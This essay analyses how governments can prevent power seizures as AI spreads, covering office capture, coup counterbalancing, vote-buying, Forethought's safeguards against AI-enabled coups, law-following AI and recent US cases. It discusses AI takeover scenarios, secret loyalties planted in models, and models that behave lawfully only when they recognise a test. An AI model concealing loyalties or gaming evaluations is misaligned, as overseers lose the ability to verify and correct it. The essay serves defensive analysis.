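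Another of the paper's authors raised a problem that good advice might not solve. People who would all gain by cooperating must still agree on how to divide the gain, and usually no division is obviously right. Suppose two ministries could save $10 million a year by limiting their competing AI systems. The larger demands $7 million because it is giving up more, and the smaller insists on half. Either division would leave both better off than no deal, but they may never agree.

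The same author imagined a leader who agrees to let his AI take over his domain after he has had a hundred years of wealth and power. If enough leaders make this deal, a more far-sighted rival may have to make it too, because she can't protect the distant future if she loses power now. A truthful adviser would not help much, since everyone involved already knows what they are giving up. Politicians facing an election in two years are under the same pressure on a much shorter timescale.

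### How kings actually lost power

Duvenaud and Kulveit both use the British monarchy to show how rulers can keep their titles while losing control. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the monarchy's loss of power was overt. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much narrower powers. In France, Louis XVI was beheaded after resisting his assembly. When Parliament later asked British kings to give up most of their remaining power, they knew what could happen to a king who refused. The commenter concluded that the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others then surrendering, which is close to the usual picture of an AI takeover.

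More recent transfers of power fit this account. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* describes how South Africa's governing elite extended the vote to all adults in response to strikes, community protests and student boycotts. In El Salvador, the elite accepted political competition after ten years of civil war. In both countries, the rulers conceded because continuing to refuse would have done them too much harm.

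Force was probably not the only cause. The commenter added that some kings and aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire and came to believe they ought to give up power. AI systems could persuade leaders in a similar way, but leaders could also choose AI that took their side. The French court had less choice, because few of the writers available to it were as witty as Voltaire.

The objection shows that the monarchy is a poor example of painless displacement. Such displacement may still be possible, since no earlier ruler could hand most of the work of government to machines. But the objection suggests that a ruler is more likely to lose power to organised rivals with money, soldiers or a parliament behind them than to a gradual drift that nobody wants. A defender therefore has good reason to keep watching people, even when the technology looks like the bigger threat.

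### What happens when nobody competes

A government could try to get rid of dangerous internal rivalry by replacing officials with AI, but this would also remove the people who might stop a leader from seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this will be tempting. AI officials, if their owners can control them, don't build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of personal conviction.

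In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a different reason for caution. He suggests that societies used to stay healthy partly because governments were too weak to run much and left the rest to competition, in which societies with harmful customs tended to lose out to others. A more competent government can manage with less competition, so its mistakes may last longer and grow. Hanson predicts that well-directed societies will improve faster and badly directed ones will decline faster. Even so, the most promising cure he can think of for this kind of decay is a method of governing he invented, which he hopes will be far more competent than existing ones.

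Hanson writes about whole societies, so his argument applies only partly to factions inside a government. Competition between societies eventually punishes bad results, but rivalry for office may reward flattery or bribery instead, as it did in China in 1958 and in Peru in the 1990s. His argument therefore supports contests that leaders lose when they govern badly, such as honest elections, but offers little support for palace intrigue.

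Removing competition doesn't guarantee better rulers either. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* gives the example of Commodus, who cared more about gladiators than government. He succeeded his father, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, in 180 AD without having to defeat better candidates. The paper traces the start of Rome's long decline to this succession, which it says had too little competition.

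### Can good values compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition even if AI does exactly what people want. One reason for hope is that a leader with good values can copy whatever works. If her rival hires better strategists, she can hire them too, and the two will differ only in what they do with power.

An official can't keep up with a rival by copying him if her values rule out the tactics that win. She won't bribe a judge or invent a scandal, and she spends time and money on people her rival ignores. An agreement can end some of these contests. For example, two ministers who waste their budgets on competing AI systems would both prefer a truce. But someone who wants power for its own sake gains nothing from a truce, and Carlsmith thinks it might be necessary to prevent such competitors from arising or growing strong. He finds that prospect frightening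 too, because whoever had the authority to do this could abuse it.

Carlsmith's main examples concern the settlement of space in the far future. One reply to Carlsmith put the chance that defence beats attack there at perhaps 80 percent. If it does, peaceful settlers could keep what they had without becoming as ruthless as their rivals. That estimate is specific to space, but the reasoning also applies to governments. An auditor with a fixed term and a guaranteed budget is hard to remove, so she can investigate a minister who is better at politics than she is, and her scruples are much less of a disadvantage.

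### Is control necessary, or enough?

Controlling internal competition is necessary if no government could prevent a takeover without it, and sufficient if every government that did it would be safe. Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the world's future: a world government that bans harmful practices, strong coordination between states, or a defensive advantage so strong that each state can ignore the pressure. None of them is necessary on its own, because either of the others might be enough, but it is hard to see how the world could succeed without at least one. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance of working if the others fail should put the risk that competition decides the future at 12.5 percent or more.

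Inside a government, the equivalents would be an authority that can forbid dangerous moves, an agreement among the factions, and offices that rivals can't easily capture. The authority and the agreement control competition. Secure offices leave rivals free to compete but limit what the winner gains.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. The chance that a contest leads to a takeover is the chance that its winner would attempt one, multiplied by the chance that the attempt would succeed. The numbers in this table are invented:

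| Situation | Winner would try | Attempt would succeed | Takeover within 50 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 20% | 10% | 64% |
| Better selection of leaders | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Tighter limits on the winner | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| Both | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| AI makes success easier, no protection | 20% | 50% | 99% |
| AI makes success easier, better selection | 2% | 50% | 39% |

Choosing better leaders and limiting the winner reduce the risk equally in this example, so controlling the selection isn't strictly necessary. Controlling the selection is also a poor substitute for limiting the winner if AI makes takeovers much easier. In the last row, the government screens out nine in ten dangerous winners and still has a 39 percent chance of losing control.

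The two protections are not independent, although the table treats them that way. Limits work only if people enforce them, and internal competition determines who those people are. Montesinos left Peru's courts and Congress in place but bribed enough of their members to stop them from constraining him. A government that ignored all internal competition could end up with limits that no one enforced.

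### Competition under rules and competition to escape them

The claim is much easier to defend if it covers only some kinds of competition. Assadi distinguishes contests set up for a purpose, such as elections, from those that grow out of many uncoordinated actions and serve no common purpose. A government needs the first kind to choose its leaders. The Globalist's *Why Democracy Needs Rules and Laws* argues that ambition should stay "contestable, reversible and bounded", which describes well what a government needs to preserve.

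Suppose one faction wins an election by promising lower taxes, and another wins a vote to let the prime minister appoint the previously independent election commission. Both may have acted lawfully. The tax cut may do more immediate harm, but only the change to the commission threatens a takeover, because the prime minister can now choose the people who will count the votes.

The line isn't always clear. Every winner changes some rules, and many of the changes are improvements. A proposal to speed up the courts may also make judges easier to dismiss. Officials can ask whether the losers would still have a fair chance to reverse the change, using people and procedures the winner doesn't control. They will sometimes disagree about the answer, but the question is much narrower than whether a government has too much rivalry.

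Ambition within the rules can even strengthen them. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* uses George Washington as its example of a leader who gave up direct power for a system that could protect his principles for longer. He stepped down after two terms as president. But the essay harshly criticizes plans that depend on leaders remaining good people, and a government can't count on every leader acting as Washington did.

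### Takeovers that start elsewhere

Even complete control over a government's internal rivalries would not prevent every takeover. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If the president sent the army to capture the data centres, the AI could defeat it, and Congress could do even less. This official need never have competed for high office, so a well-run cabinet and an honest legislature would not have stopped him.

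The decisive contest could also take place inside a company. Hadshar told Qureshi that companies with AI workforces loyal to a few people at the top might have internal power struggles. If the company's AI were powerful enough, the winner of a boardroom dispute could threaten the state without persuading any ministers. A misaligned AI system or a foreign government might not need to win any contest between people.

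In the invented example, suppose a government has both kinds of protection but also faces a 1 percent risk of an outside takeover during each contest. Its chance of losing control within 50 contests rises from 1 percent to 40 percent. Further work on internal competition could remove almost none of that risk.

Rivalry inside a government can still help an outsider. A commenter on *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* pointed out that the Spanish conquistadors exploited conflicts among the peoples of the Americas and the Persian Empire sponsored conflicts among the Greeks. A company that wanted control of an army's AI could likewise support whichever general was losing the argument over the budget, giving him a better system than his rivals had and getting its own software into the army.

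A government therefore has to stop its officials from winning control over the people and systems that limit the winner. It doesn't have to stop them from competing, and it would be more vulnerable if it did. Some contests that seem minor matter more than the fight for a senior ministry. A president who fills her cabinet with friends can still lose the next election, but she may be able to stay in office anyway if her friends also run the election commission, command the guards at parliament and hold the passwords to the army's AI.

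## Choosing controls and weighing their costs

A defender can work out which offices a president's friends must never hold all at once by imagining that a takeover has already happened. The defender lists every lawful way to reverse it and the offices each way depends on, then finds the smallest group of offices whose capture would block every reversal. If that group is a single office, one bad appointment could make a takeover permanent.

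### The smallest group that blocks every way back

Suppose a president refuses to leave when her term ends, and the country has three ways of removing her:

| Way of removing her | Offices it needs |
|---|---|
| Impeachment | The legislature votes to remove her, and the constitutional court confirms the vote |
| A court order | The court rules that she must go, and the military command enforces the ruling |
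| A new election | The legislature calls it, and the election agency runs it |

She can block any one of these by controlling either of the offices it requires, but no single office blocks all three. If she controls only the court, for example, the legislature and the election agency can still replace her. To block all three, she needs allies in charge of the legislature and the court, the court and the election agency, or the legislature and the military command.

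In a fourth route, an independent auditor proves that she is spending public money illegally, and the regional governments stop sending her tax revenue. Adding this route means she must capture three offices instead of two to block them all, because it shares no office with the other routes. If it had relied on the auditor and the court, she could still have blocked every route by capturing the legislature and the court.

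If she has a 10 percent chance of capturing each office, independently of the others, she would block all three original routes 2.8 percent of the time. Adding the separate fourth route cuts this to 0.5 percent, while adding a fourth route that reuses the court cuts it only to 2 percent.

The count is only as accurate as the list of dependencies. If the legislature sets the auditor's budget every year, whoever controls the legislature can silence the auditor too, and the count falls from three back to two. An office the president already controls counts as captured. If she can dismiss any general who defies her, the court order may have no effect from the start, and in the three-route version she would then need to capture only the legislature. Sahoo and Shenk apply similar reasoning to computing infrastructure, looking for the fewest elements whose removal blocks every violation.

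Offices also differ in how many people a plotter has to win over. Winning over a legislature of 120 may take 61 votes, but a court of five takes three and an election agency with three commissioners takes two. In this example, three judges and two commissioners could make the takeover permanent, so a defender should start with them. The finished list would help a plotter, so it shouldn't be public, but the president's office shouldn't hold the only copy.

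### Appointments and terms

Merit appointment makes it harder for one faction to fill these offices with friends. Candidates take a common examination or face a panel that the leader doesn't choose, and she has to pick from the top few. Merit appointment also reduces the advantage of flattery. In the earlier example, flatterers were twice as likely as candid officials to win each promotion, and only 11 percent of the officials left after three promotions were candid. If merit rules made flatterers only one and a half times as likely to win each promotion, 23 percent would be candid.

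Much of the burden of merit appointment falls on the elected leader, who may have to carry out a legitimate programme through officials who dislike it. Merit appointment also slows hiring, which gives her a reason to avoid the rules by making temporary appointments. Those officials are then as easy to dismiss as Peru's provisional judges. Signs that merit appointment is failing include a rising share of acting officials and a shared background that merit can't explain, such as a high command full of one man's classmates. A leader can also abuse the system by making every serving official requalify before a panel she controls and having it fail her rivals.

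Fixed terms limit how many posts one leader can fill. Suppose a nine-member court replaces one judge a year, and each judge serves a nine-year term. A president who stays for four years appoints only four of the nine judges, but one who stays for five years appoints a majority. The terms should be non-renewable, because a judge who wants a second one has a reason to please whoever grants it. The drawback is that an incompetent judge also stays for nine years.

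A president can get around fixed terms if judges leave early or if she changes the size of the court. If she has appointed three of nine judges and persuades the legislature to add four seats, she will have chosen seven of thirteen once she fills them. A cluster of early resignations, or a seat that stays empty for months, deserves an investigation. A new term limit can also serve as a purge if it applies to people already in office, since everyone who has served longer than the limit must leave at once.

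### Dividing the armed forces

Counterbalancing means dividing armed force among separate bodies so that none can seize power alone. A ruler might set up a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside the army's command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether this works by assembling data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked mostly at rulers who divided their forces and stayed in power, which made it hard to know whether the division had kept them there.

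De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed. She also used sixteen case studies to find out why, and found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. This fits Singh's account of coups. If a guard expects to lose its privileges under a new ruler, other officers know that it may fight, and they become less sure that the coup will succeed.

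But counterbalancing doesn't reduce the number of coup attempts. Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, and De Bruin points to resentment within the army as a reason. As an invented example, suppose the army has a 4 percent chance of attempting a coup in any year and half of all attempts succeed, so the government has a 2 percent chance of falling. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The risk of falling rises to 2.4 percent that year, then drops to 1.2 percent a year if the resentment fades. A government that already fears a coup may therefore be badly placed to create a new force.

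Failed coups against a divided military can also be bloodier. De Bruin finds that having several forces makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes her comparison of two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war. Dividing the military has drawbacks even without a coup. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she said that it can make the military less effective and create incentives to repress civilians.

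Her book concerns traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, and she says it doesn't cover self-coups. That is a serious gap for a constitutional government. A guard that answers only to the president protects against an army coup, but the president could also use it to close parliament. A second force helps against a self-coup only if it answers to someone else, such as the speaker of the legislature.

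Even then, it may not raise the number of offices a plotter must capture. In the three-route example, suppose a separate police force could enforce the court's order if the army refused. Capturing the legislature and the military command would no longer be enough for a permanent takeover, but capturing the court and either the legislature or the election agency still would. The plotter would still need only two offices, despite the government's spending on a second force.

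Counterbalancing has failed if the forces share a commander or a communications system that one person can switch off. Officers moving back and forth between the two forces, or a second force that never refuses the president anything, may reveal the failure long before a coup. An incumbent could also use the policy against a rival general by moving the general's best units into the new force and presenting the change as reform.

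### Getting bad news and objections to the top

Protected dissent lets an official file a written objection without being punished for it. It may slow urgent decisions, and an incompetent official might file an objection just before a bad performance review so that any dismissal looks like revenge. A more serious weakness is that retaliation is hard to prove, because an official who objects can keep her post but never be promoted again, and her colleagues learn that objecting can hurt their careers.

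When protection for experts who object fails, the objections stop, and the silence is easy to mistake for agreement. If experts would normally object to one major decision in ten, the chance of thirty decisions in a row passing without an objection is only about 4 percent. A minister with such a record should ask what has happened to the people who used to object. She shouldn't keep their names herself, though, because a file of past objections is also a list of people who have disagreed with the leader. An outside body could hold the names and pass on only the arguments, although in a small office she may guess who wrote them.

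An independent reporting channel gives a leader a second way to learn bad news. As described earlier, an inspector who saw projects for himself raised the share of bad news that reached the leader from 24 to 77 percent. Keeping him independent is expensive because his visits and measurements duplicate the ministry's work. He also becomes powerful because he knows which ministers have failed.

AI can make such a channel appear to work better than it does. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that AI-mediated advice can make failures less likely to become public and open to political challenge, even when the underlying risk hasn't fallen. Niu draws on the institutional history of imperial China and calls the resulting loss of authority "chancellorization". For example, a benefits agency might wrongly reject 100 claims a month, of which 30 lead to complaints that reach the minister. An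 AI system that answers complaints politely and closes the files could cut the 30 to ten, so the minister would see a two-thirds improvement even though the agency still wrongly rejected 100 claims. Her inspector could detect this by comparing a random sample of original claims, including those that nobody complained about, with the summaries.

Forethought recommends secure channels for whistleblowers at AI developers and protection against retaliation. It also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup, which might catch a plotter who had told no human. But if a government's systems received a million requests a month and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would send 100 false alerts a month, perhaps including one about a legal adviser who asked what counts as treason. If the alerts went to the president, she could choose which to believe.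 Sending them to both a court and the legislature's auditor would make that harder.

### Making votes harder to buy

A secret ballot stops someone who buys votes from checking how they were cast. In the earlier example of a developer who bribes three neighbours to sell a green space, secrecy raised the developer's cost from three pennies to about 200. But secrecy also stops voters from checking how their representatives voted. If votes were public, the developer would have to compensate neighbours for the blame they expected for voting yes. This would raise his cost above 200 pennies only if each neighbour expected blame worth more than about 67 pennies, or two-thirds of his loss from the sale. A legislator might face that much blame over a famous vote, but probably not over a clause in a procurement bill.

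Secret ballots make sense for choosing or removing a leader, because members need protection from the person they are voting against. Votes on laws and budgets are better held in public, since voters can't judge a representative whose votes they never see. A vote to abolish term limits is the hardest case, because members may fear the president, but the public has a strong claim to know who let her stay. Requiring a second vote after the next election would ease the conflict, because voters could at least question the candidates about the change before electing them.

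Secret voting fails if members can prove how they voted, for instance by photographing their ballots. It also fails on small panels, where a 3–0 result reveals every vote. Someone buying votes can get around secrecy by paying opponents to stay away, so an unusual number of absences on an important day is a warning sign. An incumbent can also have a friendly official miscount the secret votes. Open voting can be abused too, because an incumbent can demand a public vote of confidence to find out whom to purge.

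Disclosure rules make officials report their income, debts, gifts and meetings. These rules would have helped expose the Peruvian legislators who were secretly taking more than twice their salaries, if someone had compared their spending with their declarations. Honest people lose some privacy and may decide not to run for office. Bribers can also use published debts to find officials who need money, so it is probably better to give the full figures to an auditor and publish only broad ranges. Officials can easily leave out payments to relatives and promises of future jobs.

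Disclosure is also easy to turn against opponents, because almost anyone can make a mistake on a long form. If 80 of 100 legislators have made one, the president can use her prosecutor to ruin whichever of them she chooses. Having auditors pick names by public lottery would remove that choice, and the results would be easy to check. If the opposition holds 40 of the 100 seats, a random draw of ten names would include nine or more of its members only about once in 1,000 draws.

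Larger panels are a less reliable remedy, since a larger committee was cheaper to buy in one of the vote-buying models described earlier. Random selection works better because the buyer doesn't know whom to pay. Suppose a court has 30 judges and hears each case with a panel chosen at random that morning. The table shows how often bribed judges would form a majority of the panel.

| Judges bribed in advance | Random panel of 5 | Random panel of 15 |
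|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10 of 30 | 19% | 2.5% |
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 of 30 | 81% | 97.5% |

A buyer could control a fixed panel of five every time by bribing three of its members, but would need to bribe 15 judges for an even chance of controlling a panel drawn at random. A larger panel strengthens this protection while most judges in the pool are honest, but makes an honest majority less likely once most are corrupt.

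Drawing judges by lot means that some cases go to people who don't know the subject. The protection against bribery also disappears if weeks pass between the draw and the hearing, because a buyer then has time to bribe the chosen judges. If one judge keeps getting the sensitive cases, somebody is probably controlling the lottery. An incumbent might propose random panels to take cases away from the one court she hasn't captured, and have her own ministry run the draw.

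### Keeping a control from becoming a purge

Real threats give leaders a strong excuse to remove rivals. De Bruin notes that rulers who survive a coup frequently use it to justify repressing opponents. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan purged members of the military and the public service, arrested political opponents and shut down several media organisations. A government that responds to every plot by giving its leader emergency powers over appointments may therefore cause the concentration of power it was trying to prevent.

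One defence is to separate the power to remove people from the power to replace them. If an anti-corruption body can dismiss an election commissioner but the president chooses the successor, the president gains from every accusation against the commissioner. She gains much less if the body that appointed the commissioner also chooses the successor.

The president may still gain from empty seats on the commission. Suppose four of nine commissioners are her allies. If an inquiry suspends two of the other five, her allies hold four of the seven remaining votes and can rewrite the election rules before the inquiry reaches a verdict. Requiring five votes for every decision, however many seats are empty, would stop this. But a few suspensions or resignations could then leave the commission unable to decide anything, so someone other than the president also needs the power to appoint temporary members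 quickly.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends rules about how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways of giving more people the power to object. Developers would write the rules into their contracts with governments and into the model spec, which describes how a model should behave. AI systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties into AI. Government systems would not serve partisan interests, and no single person would control enough military AI to stage a coup.

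To enforce the rules, developers would have several independent groups try to make the models break them. They would also log how people use the models and review the logs later, because a plot may look harmless in any one conversation. Auditors searching for secret loyalties would get access to the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. Security would have to hold even against the company's most senior executives. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether someone had altered the model. The fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty built in before the model was finished, so the audits and the division of work between teams matter too.

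Forethought wants developers to tell employees, auditors, the executive and legislators from all major parties what their systems can do. Most tools for strategy and analysis would be widely available. Cyber tools would go first to people who secure critical systems, and several government bodies would oversee military tools. Sharing dangerous tools makes terrorists or foreign states more likely to get them, but keeping them in one office makes a coup easier. For the same reason, Forethought advises against merging all advanced AI development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary, though it acknowledges that such a project could reduce racing between developers and improve security.

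Military AI needs a form of counterbalancing too. One proposal would give each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through people who may refuse. Another would let the weapons act together but require several officials to approve their orders, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful ones. If all five members of a panel must approve and each is reachable within ten minutes 95 percent of the time, the panel can respond in time to only 77 percent of emergencies. If any three are enough, it can respond in time to 99.9 percent, but a plotter then needs the approval of only three members.

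De Bruin's results may not carry over to robot armies. Human guards resist a coup partly because they would lose from it, but robots have no careers to protect. Two robot armies will check each other only if the people who command them have different interests, or if the robots refuse unlawful orders. Buying the robots from different companies helps guard against secret loyalties but, as Forethought points out, only if the companies don't all rely on AI from the same developer.

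| Control | How failure would show | How an incumbent could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Senior staff get exemptions, or records have gaps | Search them for officials who asked how to impeach her |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Auditors lose access to data or code | Declare a rival's system disloyal and install her own |
| Several suppliers | Their products make identical mistakes | Drop the supplier that refuses her orders |
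| Shared access to advanced AI | The legislature gets older models or less computing power | Call opponents a security risk and cut them off |
| A hard-coded off-switch for autonomous weapons | One office holds every key, or nobody tests it | Switch off the units that would defend parliament |

Forethought accepts that a determined leader might remove many of these protections. It still expects them to help, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would lose by giving up their share of control. It also thinks many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The argument about opportunists is stronger. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can look for another supplier or pass a law, but each step takes time and warns people.

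Forethought is quite uncertain which specific rules would work best, and overly cautious ones could backfire. A safeguard that slows every engineer's work is easier to remove than a less burdensome one, because a leader who wants to remove it for her own reasons can say that she is cutting waste.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds a full legal proposal on the rule that AI must follow the law. The AI agent it proposes would be loyal to the person or office it works for but would refuse to do anything illegal for them. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

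They use the example of a prison to show why existing law isn't enough. A human warden punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine and permanently damages his eyesight. Even if the American state that runs the prison is immune from lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden forges the note, the prisoner can't sue it, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The state is still immune, and the medical staff were deceived, so he has no one to sue, and fear of punishment doesn't restrain the AI warden.

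O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, draws a parallel with Spanish law on entities without legal personality. O'Keefe and colleagues would also bar an AI system from certain government posts unless someone had shown that it rigorously follows the law, much as a criminal record can keep a person out of the FBI or the army. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that a government should verify this before it gives an agent any power, including by checking how the agent behaves when someone tells it to break the law.

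A simpler option would be to keep AI out of sensitive posts altogether. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they doubt it would last, because citizens would miss out on better services and rival states might adopt AI anyway. Officials may also need trustworthy AI to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check alone. These are good reasons to expect governments to adopt AI, though a government could still refuse to let AI command weapons or count votes.

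Law-following AI may be slower and will sometimes refuse a useful order because the law is unclear. It also won't come about by default. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that an advanced system keeps to any set of constraints, and a system that perfectly follows its employer's wishes will break the law if the employer wants it to. Passing a test doesn't prove that a model follows the law, because it may behave well only when it recognises the test. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology "plausibly desirable". That seems about right until someone can verify that a system follows the law.

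A government could detect failures by regularly giving its AI systems unlawful orders in realistic settings and recording how many they refuse, especially after an update. An incumbent could still abuse a system that passes these tests. Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let them enforce laws selectively against opponents. For example, a president could order lawful inspections of rivals' businesses but never of friends' businesses.

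### Who writes the law

A deeper objection, suggested by David Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours, is that if AI systems reliably obey the law, people who want power will compete to write it, just as he expects them to fight over the systems' instructions. He also expects that if people keep votes or vetoes that matter, there will be "an immense selection pressure" to change their minds or to let machines effectively vote. If voting weakens as Kulveit and colleagues predict, the process that is supposed to keep the law legitimate could weaken too.

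O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's own values partly because company values are contested. In 2024, Google's image generator depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, which fed complaints that AI products reflected their makers' politics. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also leaves open which laws a particular system should follow, and ties compliance to rules made by legitimate institutions. This is a sound reason to prefer law while those institutions are legitimate, but it offers little protection after a faction has captured them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that immoral acts can be legal and sometimes even compulsory. A human clerk might quietly lose the file of someone facing an unjust deportation, but a perfectly law-following system would process it.

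Someone also has to interpret the law when it is unclear. Forethought considers several ways to do this and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules privately meant, they could have intentions that the text doesn't reveal. If it defers to a committee or a court, that body could stage a coup by ruling that it holds all power. People would ignore such a ruling today, but an AI system trained to defer might not. If the AI relies on its own reading of the text, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the rules and the systems on an enormous number of strange cases before giving them power.

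Law-following AI can raise or lower the number of offices a plotter must capture. In the three-route example, if soldiers reliably obey the courts, capturing only the legislature and the military command would not be enough. But if an ordinary majority in the legislature can abolish the constitutional court, capturing the legislature alone would block impeachment, the court order and the election, because a law-following army would accept the abolition. A human general might refuse to recognise it and enforce the court's last order.

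A government could reduce this danger by separating ordinary laws from the rules that decide who makes them. Its AI systems would apply a new tax at once, but would apply a change to elections, the courts or their own instructions only after a second body had approved it and an election had taken place. A faction that wanted such a change would then have to gain control of at least two institutions and keep it through an election it might lose. The delay would also slow the correction of bad rules, so a parliament that found a dangerous flaw in its army's instructions would need a faster way to suspend them, but not to replace them.

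That would not end the competition Duvenaud describes. In an online exchange about his paper, he said that races to the bottom will remain hard to avoid because competition happens at so many levels. Factions would fight over the second body, and then over who appoints its members. But they would have to do so in several places over several years, while the people they hoped to displace could still vote them out.

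## Warning signs, with the United States and China as cases

A faction that spent years trying to capture several institutions would leave traces, such as a run of strange appointments or the sudden departure of an auditor. Ordinary governments leave the same traces. A new minister who replaces half her staff may be getting rid of people who would refuse an unlawful order, or she may only want to work with people she trusts. For each sign, a defender needs to know what other evidence would help distinguish an attempted capture from ordinary politics.

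| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty tests in appointments | An elected leader wants officials who will carry out a lawful programme | What happens to officials who carry out the programme but refuse an unlawful order or report bad news |
| Removal of independent inspectors | The inspectors did poor work, or the leader distrusts people her predecessor chose | Whether she follows the legal procedure, gives a reason for each removal and appoints successors who still publish findings against her allies |
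| Recorded votes followed by rewards | Leaders promote people who already agree with them | Whether the rewards go mainly to members who switched sides on close votes |
| AI access confined to one office | The system is dangerous, so few people should have it | Whether the legislature and the courts can use it too, and whether the restriction has an end date |
| Suppliers punished for refusing uses | The government needs a supplier that will do the whole job | Whether it simply buys elsewhere or also damages the supplier's other business |

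Suppose one government in 50 is heading for a takeover, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those governments and 30 percent of the others. A defender who sees the sign should raise her estimate of the risk from 2 percent to only about 5 percent. If she then finds evidence that appears in 60 percent of the dangerous cases with that sign but only 5 percent of the harmless ones, her estimate should rise to about 40 percent.

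Counting signs can mislead her. If all five appeared independently, the same figures would raise her estimate from 2 percent to 73 percent. But one combative president with an ambitious programme might produce all five for the same reason, in which case the last four would add very little evidence to the first.

### Civil servants and inspectors general

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revived a plan to move career officials who influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies can dismiss people in this category without most of the usual appeals. The Office of Personnel Management estimated that the change would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal workforce, and issued the final rule in February 2026. The rule did not reclassify anyone by itself, because the president chooses the posts in a separate order.

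The administration argues that managers find it too hard to remove officials who perform badly or obstruct policies that voters chose. Under Trump's order, officials in this category don't have to support him personally, but they must carry out his policies faithfully. Federal unions have sued, and critics expect presidents to use the category to replace experts with loyalists. Much of this disagreement is about how presidents will behave, so reading the rule can't settle it.

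Hiring offers slightly more evidence. In May 2025, the personnel agency told departments to ask applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities. It later said applicants could leave the answer blank. The question would be reasonable for a post that shapes policy, but it looks more like a loyalty test when put to an accountant or a nurse.

In August 2025, Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report. He alleged that the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. He had the power to remove her, and her agency had just made unusually large revisions to earlier figures. Even so, officials who have lost most of their appeal rights will probably remember her dismissal when they next have bad news to report.

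The dismissal of the inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, is better documented. Trump dismissed about 17 of them on 24 January 2025 and called it a standard thing to do. Ronald Reagan set a precedent in 1981 when he removed all the serving inspectors general, though he later rehired some. But Congress has since required the president to give it 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and Trump gave neither. Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, said there might be good reasons for the dismissals but that he wanted to hear them.

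In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have dismissed them again after giving proper notice. A president therefore loses very little by breaking this law.

The ruling does not settle why Trump dismissed the inspectors general, and the other evidence is mixed. He kept those at the departments of Justice and Homeland Security. He nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as inspector general of the Labor Department. In October 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government, then released some of it after Republican senators objected. The new inspectors' reports will be more informative than their backgrounds. The dismissals will look like a change of staff if the new inspectors criticise senior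 appointees about as often as their predecessors did, but Trump will have removed a check if critical reports stop while employees keep submitting complaints.

### Who decides when an AI model comes out

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order is meant to make advanced AI more secure but depends on companies volunteering their models for testing, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. It expressly creates no licensing requirement.

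The government has since used more forceful methods. The export order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models came that same month, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

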